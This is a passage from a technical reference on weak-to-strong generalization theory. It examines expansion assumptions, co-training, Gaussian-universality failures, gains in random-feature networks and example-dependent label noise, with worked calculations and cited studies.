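The two rows of needed values are this reference's own calculations and assume a fully robust student. On class 0, the measured expansion is above both needed values, and the student cut the teacher's error by more than half. On class 1, it is below both, and the worst student was slightly less accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish cases where the student corrects its teacher from cases where it does not.

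The class 1 result only weakly supports that. Falling short of the breakdown value means only that the theorem does not guarantee a gain. The average student was slightly more accurate than the teacher (69.1% against 67.1%), but the standard deviation across runs was 4.6 points, so the difference could easily be noise. On class 0, the average error of 4.5% slightly exceeds the worst case of 4%, but both are far below the teacher's 11%.

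Lang and colleagues also left the robustness term out when they computed the ceilings, which is a larger gap. With the measured c, the simplified theorem still guarantees a gain on class 0 if the student is non-robust on up to about 7% of the labelled reviews, and the tighter version allows up to about 26%. These limits are also this reference's own calculations. The published figures don't show whether the student met them. A review counts as non-robust if even one of its paraphrases gets a different answer, and a long review has a very large number of paraphrases.

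The same experiment shows how a student can fail when its hypothesis class is wrong for the task. A student that saw only which words a review contained copied the rule exactly on the labelled reviews, but classified every unlabelled review as negative.

### Examples the teacher left unlabelled

A second theorem covers the other 94% of reviews. It requires unlabelled examples to have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. If a robust student errs on an unlabelled example, it also errs on that example's correctly labelled neighbours. If it gets the unlabelled example right, it is right on the wrongly labelled neighbours. Both cases create disagreement with the teacher, so the misfit limits how often the student can err. For a fully robust student,

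error on unlabelled examples ≤ the larger of q and (m − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)),

provided that m is below c(1 − q − α).

Guessing is a fair baseline here, since the teacher doesn't label these examples. Lang and colleagues used a version of the bound with separate constants for the two kinds of neighbour, which gave upper bounds on the error of 0.37 for class 0 and 0.33 for class 1. The worst actual errors were 0.16 and 0.29, respectively. Over the whole test set, the student's accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

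The class 0 ceiling is very sensitive to the measured expansion towards correctly labelled reviews. That expansion was only 0.16, and if it fell to about 0.15 with the other figures held fixed, the ceiling would reach 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. The student did far better than that, so the theorem explains little of its success on these reviews.

### Estimating expansion from data

A sample seldom contains two similar reviews, so Lang and colleagues generated neighbours instead of counting them. A paraphrase model rewrote each wrongly labelled review without either of the two words, and GPT-4 then rewrote the result to include the word that makes the rule label it correctly. A classifier trained on true labels screened out rewrites that changed the sentiment. The estimate of c for one student is the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose rewritten version the student gets right,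 divided by the student's accuracy on correctly labelled reviews. The reported c is the smallest estimate across the five trained students.

This estimate can be too low or too high. Each review gets only one generated neighbour, and it may have others that the student gets right, so the ratio for a given student tends to be too low. But the theorem needs the smallest ratio over the whole class of students, and a sample of five probably doesn't include the worst one, which would make the estimate too high. Finding the worst of all possible subsets is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. It is an open question whether the restricted family of subsets in the theorem is easier to search.

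A heuristic search like this one is therefore better at revealing a failure than at ruling one out. A low ratio for one student is evidence against the assumption, although a better paraphraser might raise that ratio. High ratios for five students do not rule out a low ratio for a sixth. The worst case does not matter for a student that already exists, because the four steps above use only that student's own ratio. But computing that ratio requires true labels, and anyone who has them can measure the gain directly.

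Sampling error is a further problem. If the measurement used the test set, it included roughly 110 wrongly labelled reviews in class 0 and 165 in class 1, so each ratio has a standard error of about 0.04. The class 1 shortfall against the tighter requirement is 0.06, which could be due to chance. The paper also proves that the estimate converges to the true value for all students in the student class at once, but the constants are large. Even for the simplest kind of student class, estimating c to within 0.1 would take at least tens of thousands of wrongly labelled examples.

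The result also depends on the direction in which expansion is measured, so a figure measured for one theorem is little evidence about whether another applies. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2020), on models that learn from their own predictions, needs sets of wrongly labelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. In that direction, Lang and colleagues measured expansion of only 0.17 for class 0 and 0.32 for class 1. The theorem requires more than α/(1 − α), which is 0.12 for class 0 and 0.49 for class 1, so it does not apply to class 1.

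### Co-training as the extreme case

Blum and Mitchell (1998) studied examples that come with two separate descriptions, or views. For instance, a web page can be described by the words on it and by the words in links that point to it. In the weak-to-strong version of their setting, the teacher uses only the first view and the student only the second. The key assumption is that the views are independent given the true class, so among pages of the same class, the teacher's errors are unrelated to the second view.

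Let two examples be neighbours if they have the same second view. The student cannot distinguish neighbours, so it is robust everywhere. By independence, any set the student can pick out is as common among wrongly labelled examples as among correctly labelled ones. This gives c = 1 and q = 0.

The misfit then reveals the student's error. Suppose there are two classes and the student errs at rate e. It disagrees with the teacher when exactly one of them is wrong, so

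m = e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α, which gives e = (m − α)/(1 − 2α).

The student beats its teacher as long as the misfit m is below 2α(1 − α), where α is the teacher's error. If α is 0.11, any misfit below about 0.196 is enough.

The movie reviews show how far real data can be from this case. For class 0, the formula predicts a student error of about 0.013, a third or less of the actual error. For class 1, it predicts −0.12, which is impossible. Under independence, the misfit cannot be lower than the teacher's error, but here the misfit was 0.29 and the teacher's error was 0.33. The student had learned to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes, as might be expected when both use the same words as input. It is rare for an assumption to fail such a simple check, although the check requires knowing the teacher's error.

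### Students that are robust only on average

Near almost any example, there are usually a few odd inputs on which a trained network's answer changes, so requiring the same answer on every neighbour is unrealistic. Lang and colleagues therefore also prove their theorems for a student that gives the same answer on most neighbours of most examples. If the student's answers on an example and a random neighbour differ with average probability γ, then at most a fraction γ/η of examples get a different answer from more than a fraction η of their neighbours. With γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, that is at most 10% of examples. The fraction γ/η replaces ρ in the inequality.

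In exchange, the data must satisfy a stronger condition, called robust expansion. Ordinary expansion can hold because of a few rare links. For example, a set might reach most of the wrongly labelled examples through unusual paraphrases that make up 1% of its links, and a student could fail on just those links and still be robust on average. Robust expansion rules this out by requiring the set's neighbourhood to stay large after removing any fraction η of its links, weighted by how common the linked examples are.

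A larger η makes it easier for the student to meet the theorem's conditions but leaves fewer usable links, so c falls. The movie-review measurements cover only ordinary expansion, not the expansion required by the version of the theorem that best fits real networks.

### Overlap between easy and hard features

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) explains more concretely where useful neighbours come from. Some examples contain an easy pattern that the teacher can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. The teacher labels the overlapping examples well because of the easy pattern. The student learns the hard pattern from them and can then apply it to examples that lack the easy one.

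Their theorem assumes expansion between overlapping examples with correct labels and hard-only examples with wrong ones. For a fully robust student, their inequality guarantees a gain on the hard-only examples if

c > (misfit on hard-only examples) / [2 × teacher's error there × (1 − misfit on correctly labelled overlapping examples)].

Suppose the teacher guesses at random on the hard-only examples, for an error of 0.5, and the student gets them all right. If the misfit on the overlapping examples is 0.05, c must exceed about 0.53. This breakdown value is again this reference's own calculation, and it is close to those for the movie reviews.

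Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, using a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They also used nine datasets in which a label model combined hand-written rules. They couldn't know in advance which examples overlapped, so they had to guess. They classed the examples on which the teacher was least confident as hard-only. Of the rest, they classed as overlapping those whose features most resembled a hard-only example. They then trained students on mixtures with between 0% and 100% overlap.

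Students generally improved as the share of overlap rose. They could end up worse than the teacher when there was little overlap, but came close to students trained on true labels when there was a lot. This supports the mechanism but does not measure c. Raising the share of overlap also removes the examples on which the teacher was least confident, so part of the improvement may come from cleaner labels. In a synthetic experiment where the overlap was known exactly, the gain came mainly from the hard-only examples, as the theory predicts.

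More recently, *DC-W2S* (2026) used neighbourhoods to train process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, on weak labels for biology problems. One of its theorems shows that training a model to be stable across each step's neighbourhood adds no complexity penalty to the bound on its error. This makes a robust student seem feasible, but the theorem does not establish that wrongly labelled steps have correctly labelled neighbours.

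This is probably the harder condition to meet with human supervisors. In the movie reviews, a single word caused each mistake, so changing that word produced a correctly labelled neighbour. Similarly, if a person prefers a chatbot's answer because it sounds confident, they may label a plainer rewrite of it correctly. But if they err because the subject is too difficult, they will probably misjudge every paraphrase too, so c is close to zero when neighbours are defined as paraphrases.

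## When features are not Gaussian

Wu and Sahai specify the distribution of the data almost completely, rather than assuming the neighbours that expansion requires. They reach a stronger conclusion, in which a teacher barely better than chance trains a nearly perfect student. Their result is less sensitive to their most conspicuous assumption, that the features are Gaussian, than to whether the true label follows the directions in which the student's features vary most.

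### From guessing to near-perfect accuracy

In Wu and Sahai's model, each example is a long list of Gaussian features. A few directions have high variance and all the others have the same low variance, which is called a spiked covariance model. The true label is the sign of the example's position along one of the high-variance directions. The teacher uses a subset of the student's features, in which the high-variance directions stand out less.

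The teacher trains on n true labels and then labels a larger set of new examples for the student. Both models are linear, and both use the smallest weights that reproduce every training label. The student can represent the teacher's function exactly, so its gain must have a different source than in the misfit theorem, where the student improves on the teacher because it cannot fully copy it. The misfit theorem holds without Gaussian features.

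The student copies every weak label it trains on, but it can still do better than its weak teacher on new examples. This effect, called benign overfitting, is possible because the student has far more features than labels. To reproduce a wrong label, it spreads tiny weights over thousands of low-variance features, which hardly affect its answers on other examples. Meanwhile, every weak label contains a little information about the true direction, and this information adds up across the training set.

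Wu and Sahai describe the student's features by three exponents, p, q and r. With n true labels, the student has n^p features, and n^r high-variance directions hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. The teacher has its own exponents p′, q′ and r′, and there are n^u weak labels. Here is an example with n = 1,000.

| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents (p, q, r) | 1.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 1.7, 0.9, 0.5 |
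| Number of features | about 251,000 | about 126,000 |
| High-variance directions | about 32 | about 32 |
| Their share of the total variance | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Variance of each, relative to the other directions | about 32 | about 8 |

The theorem's conditions are inequalities between the exponents:

1. The teacher's accuracy tends to chance if p′ + 1 < 2(q′ + r′). Here 2.7 < 2.8, so it does.
2. The student succeeds if u > q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)). The smaller of the two terms in brackets is 0.2, so u must exceed 1.2.
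3. The theorem applies only if u < q + r, which is 1.3, and u < (p + 1 + q + r − q′ − r′)/2, which is 1.35.

Together they require 1.2 < u < 1.3, or between about 4,000 and 8,000 weak labels. With fewer labels, the student's accuracy also tends to chance, according to the theorem, which does not cover the case of more labels.

The window is narrow, and a small change in the teacher can close it. Raising the teacher's q′ from 0.9 to 1.0 moves the lower limit to 1.3, where it meets the upper limit. At n = 1,000, that change lowers the share of variance in the teacher's high-variance directions only from 0.2% to 0.1%.

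This student would also succeed if it trained directly on the 1,000 true labels, so the teacher is arguably unnecessary here. Wu and Sahai point out that this is not always the case. For example, a student with exponents 1.8, 0.95 and 0.5 fails on 1,000 true labels but succeeds on roughly 16,000 to 22,000 weak labels from a teacher with exponents 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5.

### What the Gaussian assumption does in the proof

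To predict a label, the student computes a score, a weighted sum of the features, and takes its sign. The true label is the sign of x, the example's position along the true direction. If the features are Gaussian, the score splits, up to scale, into

score = λx + g,

where g is Gaussian noise independent of x. The split relies on a special property of Gaussian variables, that being uncorrelated makes them independent. The number λ measures how much of the true direction survives training relative to everything else the student picked up. The student's accuracy is then exactly

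1/2 + arctan(λ)/π.

A λ of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 75%, about 3.1 gives 90%, and about 32 gives 99%. The rest of the proof determines whether λ tends to zero or infinity as n grows.

That growth is slow. By this reference's estimate, which keeps the constants that the theorem drops, the teacher in the example is about 66% accurate at n = 1,000, and the student is about 75% accurate with 4,000 weak labels and 76% with 8,000. Reaching 90% would take about 120,000 true labels and four million weak ones. At realistic sizes, the theorem's jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy therefore looks like the modest gains that Burns and colleagues measured.

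The same calculation suggests that the lower edge of the window is too high. The theorem's formula for that edge contains q′ and r′ but not p′, although the teacher's accuracy depends on all three. Under this formula, a nearly perfect teacher would need as many extra labels as a poor one. The discrepancy appears to come from a step in the proof that treats the teacher's raw weights as the direction that determines its labels. Each weight should first be multiplied by the standard deviation of its feature. With that correction, the lower edge in the example falls below 1,000 weak labels, and the window closes at a q′ of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The guarantee of success should still hold, because the correction makes the teacher's labels more informative, but the predicted failures between 1,000 and 4,000 labels would not occur.

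Wu and Sahai tested the theorem in simulations with n = 50 and up to about 160 weak labels. The student succeeded or failed as they predicted, but the simulations were too small to locate the threshold precisely. A simpler student, which only averages the examples of each class, did much better than the one that fits every label. Averaging resembles the first few steps of gradient descent, so this result agrees with the finding that stopping early helps.

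Even when the features are not Gaussian, the noise g will often be close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, because it is a sum of many small contributions. The position x is a single quantity, so no averaging makes it Gaussian. If we keep the noise Gaussian, fix the variance of x and let its distribution be anything, a λ of 1 is compatible with any accuracy from just above 50% up to 84%. This identified set is again this reference's own calculation. Accuracy reaches 84% when the examples form two tight groups, one on each side of the boundary, and approaches 50% when nearly all examples lie very close to the boundary and a few lie far away.

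The limit depends less on the distribution of x than these figures do. If λ tends to infinity, accuracy tends to 100% for any fixed distribution that puts no examples exactly on the boundary. Non-Gaussian features are therefore more likely to change how fast the student improves than whether it improves. When the examples form two tight groups, the Gaussian formula underestimates accuracy. At a λ of 3.1, it gives 90%, while the true accuracy would be 99.9%.

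Wu and Sahai expect, but have not proved, that their proof extends to sub-Gaussian features, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. They chose this condition because their proof needs one that still holds after the features are rotated. But the proof also removes the directions tied to the labels and treats what remains as independent of the labels. An extension would have to justify that step in another way.

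### The label has to follow a high-variance direction

Wu and Sahai also assume that the label depends on a single high-variance direction. They argue heuristically that the sharp transition requires something close to this assumption. Without it, accuracy would rise from one constant level to another but stay below 100%.

To see how high that ceiling is, suppose part of the label direction lies among the low-variance features, and the student learns the high-variance part perfectly but none of the rest. The student's error is then the angle between its direction and the true one, divided by 180 degrees. We calculated the ceilings in the table for this report.

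| Share of the label direction (squared length) in low-variance features | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 89.8% |
| 50% | 75% |

As with realizability, small violations cause large errors, because the error grows with the square root of the missing share. More weak labels don't help if the student can't learn the low-variance part.

A second problem arises if we drop the assumption that there are only two levels of variance. If all high-variance directions have the same variance, the label can depend on any mixture of them, because we can rotate the axes until the mixture is itself one of the directions. With unequal variances, this argument fails. The student learns each direction in proportion to its variance, so it overweights those with more variance. If the label depends equally on two directions and one has twice the variance of the other,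 the ceiling is again about 90%.

Real features usually have many levels of variance, which also creates a risk that the student will imitate the teacher's mistakes. Wu and Sahai consider adding a third level between high and low. If the teacher's mistakes lie along a direction of intermediate variance in the student's features, the student will eventually learn them from enough weak labels. Before it has fully learned either the truth or the mistakes, it increases the weight of the truth relative to the mistakes by the ratio of their variances. The student therefore has an advantage only if its features give the truth more variance than the teacher's mistakes. Even with Gaussian features, the advantage disappears if the two variances are equal, and the student does worse than its teacher if the mistakes have more variance.

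### Gaussian universality and where it fails

Gaussian universality gives theorists reason to hope that results for Gaussian features apply more widely. It is the property that replacing real features with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance leaves a model's performance unchanged. Where it holds, theorists only have to model the covariance correctly.

Whether Gaussian predictions hold for non-Gaussian features often depends on the loss function. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) trained linear models on 50 examples with 30 features, each with a two-peaked distribution. The target was a linear function plus noise. With squared loss, replacing the features with Gaussian ones predicted the test error correctly, although the model's scores were plainly not Gaussian. The prediction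 failed once they mixed some absolute error into the loss. Gaussian predictions were also wrong about a classifier's performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Squared error depends only on the distribution's mean and covariance, because it expands into averages of products of two quantities. Absolute error and accuracy depend on the distribution's whole shape. Yaakoubi and colleagues find that the score is Gaussian only if its informative part, which comes from the average trained model, is Gaussian. The rest of the score comes from random variation between training sets and is Gaussian either way. Their general formulas rely on a conjecture that extends a theorem about Gaussian matrices to other distributions.

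In *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, Mai and Liao (2025) study classification when each example is built from independent factors. A few factors are informative, meaning their average depends on the class, and the many others are noise. Mai and Liao prove that a Gaussian substitute for the data gives the right accuracy exactly when the informative factors are Gaussian within each class. The noise factors can have almost any distribution.

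Suppose there is one informative factor, which averages +1.41 in one class and −1.41 in the other, with a variance of 1 within each. A classifier that uses the sign of this factor is 92.1% accurate if the variation around each average is Gaussian, 90.8% if it is uniform, and 100% if it takes only the values +1 and −1. The three cases have the same means and covariances, so a Gaussian substitute would give 92.1% for all of them.

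Mai and Liao also show that training with squared loss produces equivalent classifiers on the real data and on the Gaussian substitute. The classifier's accuracy on real examples still depends on their true distribution. Wu and Sahai's student is close to this case, because it fits its training data exactly, which is the limit of least squares as the penalty goes to zero, and it is evaluated by accuracy. A Gaussian analysis could therefore describe the trained student well and still predict the wrong gain.

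A student that trains with a loss other than squared loss can adapt to informative factors that are not Gaussian. In one of Mai and Liao's experiments, logistic loss, a standard choice for classifiers, beat squared loss when an informative factor took only two values, even when squared loss had the best possible penalty. It had no such advantage when the factors were Gaussian. Gaussian theory can therefore understate what a classifier will learn. But these comparisons use true labels, and a student that adapts more readily to its labels could also learn more of a teacher's mistakes.

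Heavy-tailed features can break universality in a different way. Mai and Liao review models in which one random factor multiplies all the features of an example, so some examples have large values in every feature. Averaging over many features doesn't remove this shared factor, and the error of penalised regression depends on its distribution.

Wu and Sahai's student is affected less than a regression model, because multiplying a test example by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its score. The factor matters only in training, where examples with a small factor need larger weights and so count for more. By this reference's own calculation, λ is multiplied by the average of 1/a divided by the square root of the average of 1/a², where a is the shared factor. If half the examples have a factor of 0.5 and half have a factor of 1.32, λ falls by about 9%, and an accuracy of 75% falls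 to 73.5%.

Universality can fail even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) study random-feature networks, whose features are fixed nonlinear functions of the inputs. Earlier work had shown that Gaussian substitutes are accurate when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion to the input dimension. Wen, Hu and colleagues let both numbers grow in proportion to the square of the input dimension, and compare two targets for which the Gaussian substitute makes the same predictions.

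The first target is a polynomial with random coefficients that involves all the inputs, and the predictions for it are correct under every loss tested. The second target depends on a single direction in the inputs. The predictions for this target fail if either training or testing uses anything other than squared loss, including when the test measures accuracy. The student's score then contains the square of a Gaussian variable, whose effect remains detectable however many features there are.

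In outline, the repair is to keep the Gaussian substitute for most of the features and add the few non-Gaussian components tied to the target. This requires knowing which directions the target depends on. Both of these cases would pass a test for Gaussian inputs, like those discussed in "When a fraction of the data is corrupted", because the inputs are the same and only the target differs.

### Gains in random-feature networks

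A student can also outperform its teacher when the two are random-feature networks that differ only in size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher with few random features and a student with a very large number. The teacher trains until it has the lowest squared error its features allow. The student trains on the teacher's answers by gradient descent and stops early.

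Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. A small teacher's errors are spread over many low-variance directions, because it combines a few random features that are only partly aligned with the target. If the target lies in the high-variance directions, a student whose training stops at the right time learns the target and few of the teacher's errors. If training continues, the student learns the teacher's function, including its errors.

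How much of this needs Gaussian features depends on the claim. Medvedev and colleagues prove the following, with the target scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1:

- For networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, inputs spread evenly over a sphere and suitable polynomial targets, the student's error divided by the teacher's tends to zero as the teacher grows. This needs no universality.
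- For the same networks, the student's error is at most about the teacher's error to the power 1.49. This does assume universality, because they need it to show that the teacher's own error isn't too small.
- For linear networks on Gaussian inputs with two levels of variance, the student's error is at most about the square of the teacher's. This needs no universality, since the inputs really are Gaussian.

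In their simulations, the fitted powers were 1.85 for ReLU networks and 2.03 for linear ones.

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the student's error that holds for any distribution of inputs. The student's squared error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's squared error, and the exact bound is much stricter for poor teachers. The student's error could be as low as 0.009 when the teacher's is 0.1, but it is at least 0.65 when the teacher's is 0.9 and at least 0.90 when the teacher's is 0.99. In a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's answers, every student's error is still at least a quarter of the square of the first teacher's.

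This limit does not contradict Wu and Sahai, whose nearly useless teacher produces a nearly perfect student, because the two results use different measures of error. A teacher with little information about the target minimises its squared error by giving answers close to zero. A student that stops training early gives answers that are no larger on average, so its squared error stays high even if its answers have exactly the right pattern. Classification accuracy depends only on the sign of an answer, so even a very small answer can be correct. The limit therefore applies to tasks with numerical answers and does not rule out large gains in classification.

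*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* assumes universality, which lets it derive the rate of improvement at every stopping time. At best, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's error. The student reaches this rate when the target is a spherical harmonic, a pattern on the sphere with a single degree of complexity, and the teacher has enough features to learn that degree.

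Targets that mix degrees can do worse. The paper adds a very small degree-four part to a degree-two target in d dimensions and tries two teachers:

- A teacher with about d³ features can learn the degree-two part but not the degree-four part. If the latter makes up a share of the target proportional to 1/d, the student improves on the teacher by a constant factor at most, however long it trains. The teacher's error still tends to zero, so a low teacher error does not guarantee a large gain.
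- A teacher with about d⁵ features can learn both parts. But by the time the student has learned a small enough degree-four part, it has also copied some of the teacher's mistakes at that degree. Its error is then the teacher's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2.

The second student's advantage still grows as a power of d for any target that the teacher has enough features to learn completely. This holds as long as the student stops after learning the target's highest degree and before reaching the degrees at the edge of the teacher's capacity.

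The paper's universality assumption requires the predicted errors to become exact as d grows, but a much weaker assumption would be enough to conclude that the student beats the teacher. Ignoring constants, if the teacher's error is 0.01 and the rate is quadratic, the student's predicted error is 0.0001, so the predicted ratio of the two errors could be wrong by a factor of 100 before the gain disappeared. With the power 5/3, that factor is about 22. For the teacher with d³ features, the student improves only by a constant factor, so the tolerance is that constant. These tolerances are this reference's calculations.

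Universality is more plausible here than in classification, because both training and testing use squared error. The simulations in up to 28 dimensions match the formulas closely. There is no proof because existing results cover a model trained on true labels, while the student here trains on another trained model's output.

### How language-model features compare

Wu and Sahai suggest two ways their linear model could describe a language model. One is a linear classifier trained on the language model's internal activations. The other is light finetuning, in which the weights change so little that the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to each weight.

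The final layer of Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, has only 4,096 features. A linear classifier on that layer cannot in general reproduce 8,000 weak labels exactly, so the theorem would not cover it. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once labels greatly outnumber features. Light finetuning gives billions of features, more than enough for an exact fit, but treating those features as fixed is an approximation that fails when finetuning changes them.

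Evidence on the Gaussian assumption is mixed. Wen, Hu and colleagues cite many studies in which Gaussian substitutes accurately predicted how models perform on features from trained networks and on real data, but the MNIST experiment of Yaakoubi and colleagues is a counterexample. The feature that decides the label matters most for accuracy, and it may also be the least likely to be Gaussian. If a large model clearly separates positive from negative film reviews, its sentiment feature should have two peaks, one for each class, whereas a single Gaussian has most of its examples near the middle, where the classes meet. When the classes are well separated, assuming a Gaussian therefore makes the theory too pessimistic.

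Alignment is harder to assume, as Wu and Sahai acknowledge. One could check a given student by finding its high-variance directions and measuring how much of the label direction they contain. The first step needs no labels, but under the theorem's conditions it needs more examples than the student trains on, about 8,000 in the instance above. Below that number, principal component analysis, the standard method for finding these directions, fails to recover them. The second step needs clean labels.

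## When label errors depend on the example

What a student can learn also depends on which labels the teacher gets wrong. If the errors are random, a student with enough labels can become almost perfect, even when the teacher is wrong 40% of the time. But if the teacher is usually wrong about some recognisable kind of example, the student learns the wrong answer for that kind, and more labels don't help.

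### From random flips to fixed mistakes

Theorists usually describe a teacher's mistakes by the probability that it mislabels a particular example. The table lists the main assumptions about this probability, from mildest to most severe, for tasks where each example has one correct label out of two. A flexible student is one that can learn a separate answer for every group of examples it can tell apart.

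| Type of error | Probability of a wrong label | Flexible student with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | The same for every example, below one half | Reaches the truth |
| Class-dependent | One value for each true class | Reaches the truth if both values are below one half |
| Input-dependent, bounded | Varies between examples, always below one half | Reaches the truth, but slowly where the probability is near one half |
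| Input-dependent, unbounded | Varies, and exceeds one half for some examples | Is wrong wherever it exceeds one half |
| Fixed by the input | Either 0 or 1 | Copies the teacher |

Angluin and Laird introduced the uniform model in 1988, and theorists still use it as a benchmark. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys these models and several in between. Tsybakov noise, for example, lets the probability of a wrong label get arbitrarily close to one half, as long as few examples have a probability that close.

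Suppose the teacher gets each label wrong with probability η, whatever the example, and let R be the student's true error. As in co-training, the student and the teacher disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R + η(1 − R). Work on label noise calls this misfit the noisy risk, and rearranging gives

noisy risk = η + (1 − 2η)R.

When η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so the student that best fits the noisy labels also has the lowest true error. Diochnos points out that this holds even without realizability, when no student in the class is perfect. If the class contains a perfect student, its misfit equals η, so measuring that misfit gives the teacher's error without any clean labels.

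The noise does slow learning down. It shrinks every difference between two students by a factor of 1 − 2η, and detecting the smaller difference takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. That is about twice as many when 15% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are. Suppose we choose among a million possible students, one of which is perfect, and want an error below 5% with 95% probability. By Angluin and Laird's theorem, about 29,000 labels are enough at a 15% error rate and 350,000 at 40%.

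If the error rate depends only on the true class and both rates are below one half, a student trained on the weak labels can still classify clear-cut examples correctly but may get ambiguous ones wrong. In the movie-review experiment of Lang and colleagues, the two-word rule mislabelled 11% of negative reviews and 33% of positive ones. If those mistakes had depended only on the class, a flexible student would have called a review positive only when its chance of being positive was above about 70%, instead of 50%. Anyone who knows the two rates can correct for this by moving the threshold. The correction works even if one rate exceeds one half, provided the two add up to less than one.

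Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan showed in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) that a flexible student also reaches the right answers when the error rate varies between examples but stays below one half. A student's excess error is its error minus the lowest achievable error. If no example's error rate exceeds ρ, the student's excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on the noisy labels. This factor is 5 when ρ is 0.4 and 50 when ρ is 0.49. The result covers accuracy but not measures such as the F-score, for which noise can change which classifier is best.

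It can also fail for an inflexible student. Suppose 55% of examples are positive, and the teacher mislabels 40% of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Only 33% of the labels are then positive, so a student that has to give every example the same answer chooses "negative" and is wrong 55% of the time, whereas "positive" would have been wrong 45% of the time. Uniform flips never make the less accurate of two students fit the labels better in this way.

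### A group the teacher usually gets wrong

Now suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of the examples in a group that makes up 90% of the data, and 60% of the examples in the smaller group that makes up the rest. Its average error is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 15%. If the teacher instead flipped 15% of labels uniformly at random, a flexible student would reach zero error with enough labels. But here most labels in the smaller group are wrong, so the student that fits the labels best is wrong on every example in that group. Its error levels off at 10%, however many labels it is trained on.

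This student still beats its teacher, but by 5 percentage points instead of 15. Where the teacher's error rate r is below one half, a flexible student corrects every mistake and gains r in accuracy over the teacher. Where r is above one half, the student learns the wrong label even for examples the teacher labeled correctly, and loses 1 − r. In the example, the net gain is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.05.

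The breakdown value is therefore an error rate of one half on any group the student can distinguish. As the error rate crosses that value, the student goes from getting the whole group right to getting it all wrong. The student remains more accurate than its weak teacher overall as long as it corrects more of the teacher's errors than it adds. With error rates of 10% and 60% on two groups, this advantage disappears once the badly labelled group makes up a fifth of all examples.

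The teacher's average error alone guarantees very little. Diochnos describes an adversary who can raise a student's error to ε by changing slightly more than ε/2 of the labels. The adversary makes all the changes in one part of the data, flipping just over half the labels there. By the same reasoning, a teacher with an average error of 15% could leave a flexible student with an error of almost 30%.

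With more than two classes, the student goes wrong when one particular wrong label becomes more common than the right one, which can take a much higher error rate than with two classes. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that with ten classes and mistakes spread evenly across the wrong classes, a student can still learn the correct labels when almost 90% of the labels it sees are wrong.

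Nobody can tell from the teacher's labels alone that a group has passed the breakdown value. If 60% of the labels in a group are negative and 40% are positive, the majority may be right or wrong, and the student's misfit is 40% either way. Clean labels can distinguish the two cases. With a hundred of them from the small group, an error rate of 60% would be two standard errors above one half. But if nobody suspects that group, it takes about a thousand randomly chosen clean labels to include a hundred from it.

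Better training methods can't solve this problem either. Let ε be the share of examples on which the most likely noisy label differs from the most likely true one. For two classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that any method that sees only noisy labels has an excess error of at least ε/2 in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Ignoring the noise gives an excess error of at most ε. In the example with two groups, these bounds are 5% and 10%. A learner would reach 5% if it knew which examples were in the bad group and guessed at random on them. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also proves a lower bound on the error that is proportional to the noise level.

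### How human labels go wrong

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested whether real label errors depend only on the true class in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*. They used Clothing1M, which has a million clothing images in 14 classes and many wrong labels. If errors depended only on the class, nothing in an image would show whether its label was wrong, and any model would disagree with at least 38% of the labels on new images. A network trained on half of the images disagreed with only 16% of the labels on the other half.

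They put the probability of such a result under the class-only assumption below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. They treat the 38% as exact, although it is an estimate from a much smaller set of checked labels, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain a 22-point gap. The result also shows how readily a network learns label errors. At least 38% of the labels were wrong, so a network whose predictions differed from only 16% of the labels must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 22% of the held-out images.

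In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label all the training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each of these standard datasets has 50,000 tiny training images whose true labels are known. The researchers did not use the true labels to decide which work to accept.

In the first dataset, CIFAR-10N, three workers assigned each image to one of ten classes. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was wrong 9% of the time. Wei and colleagues also built a deliberately bad set that uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong. In CIFAR-100N, one worker per image chose among 20 broad categories, and was wrong 26% of the time, then among 100 classes, and was wrong 40% of the time.

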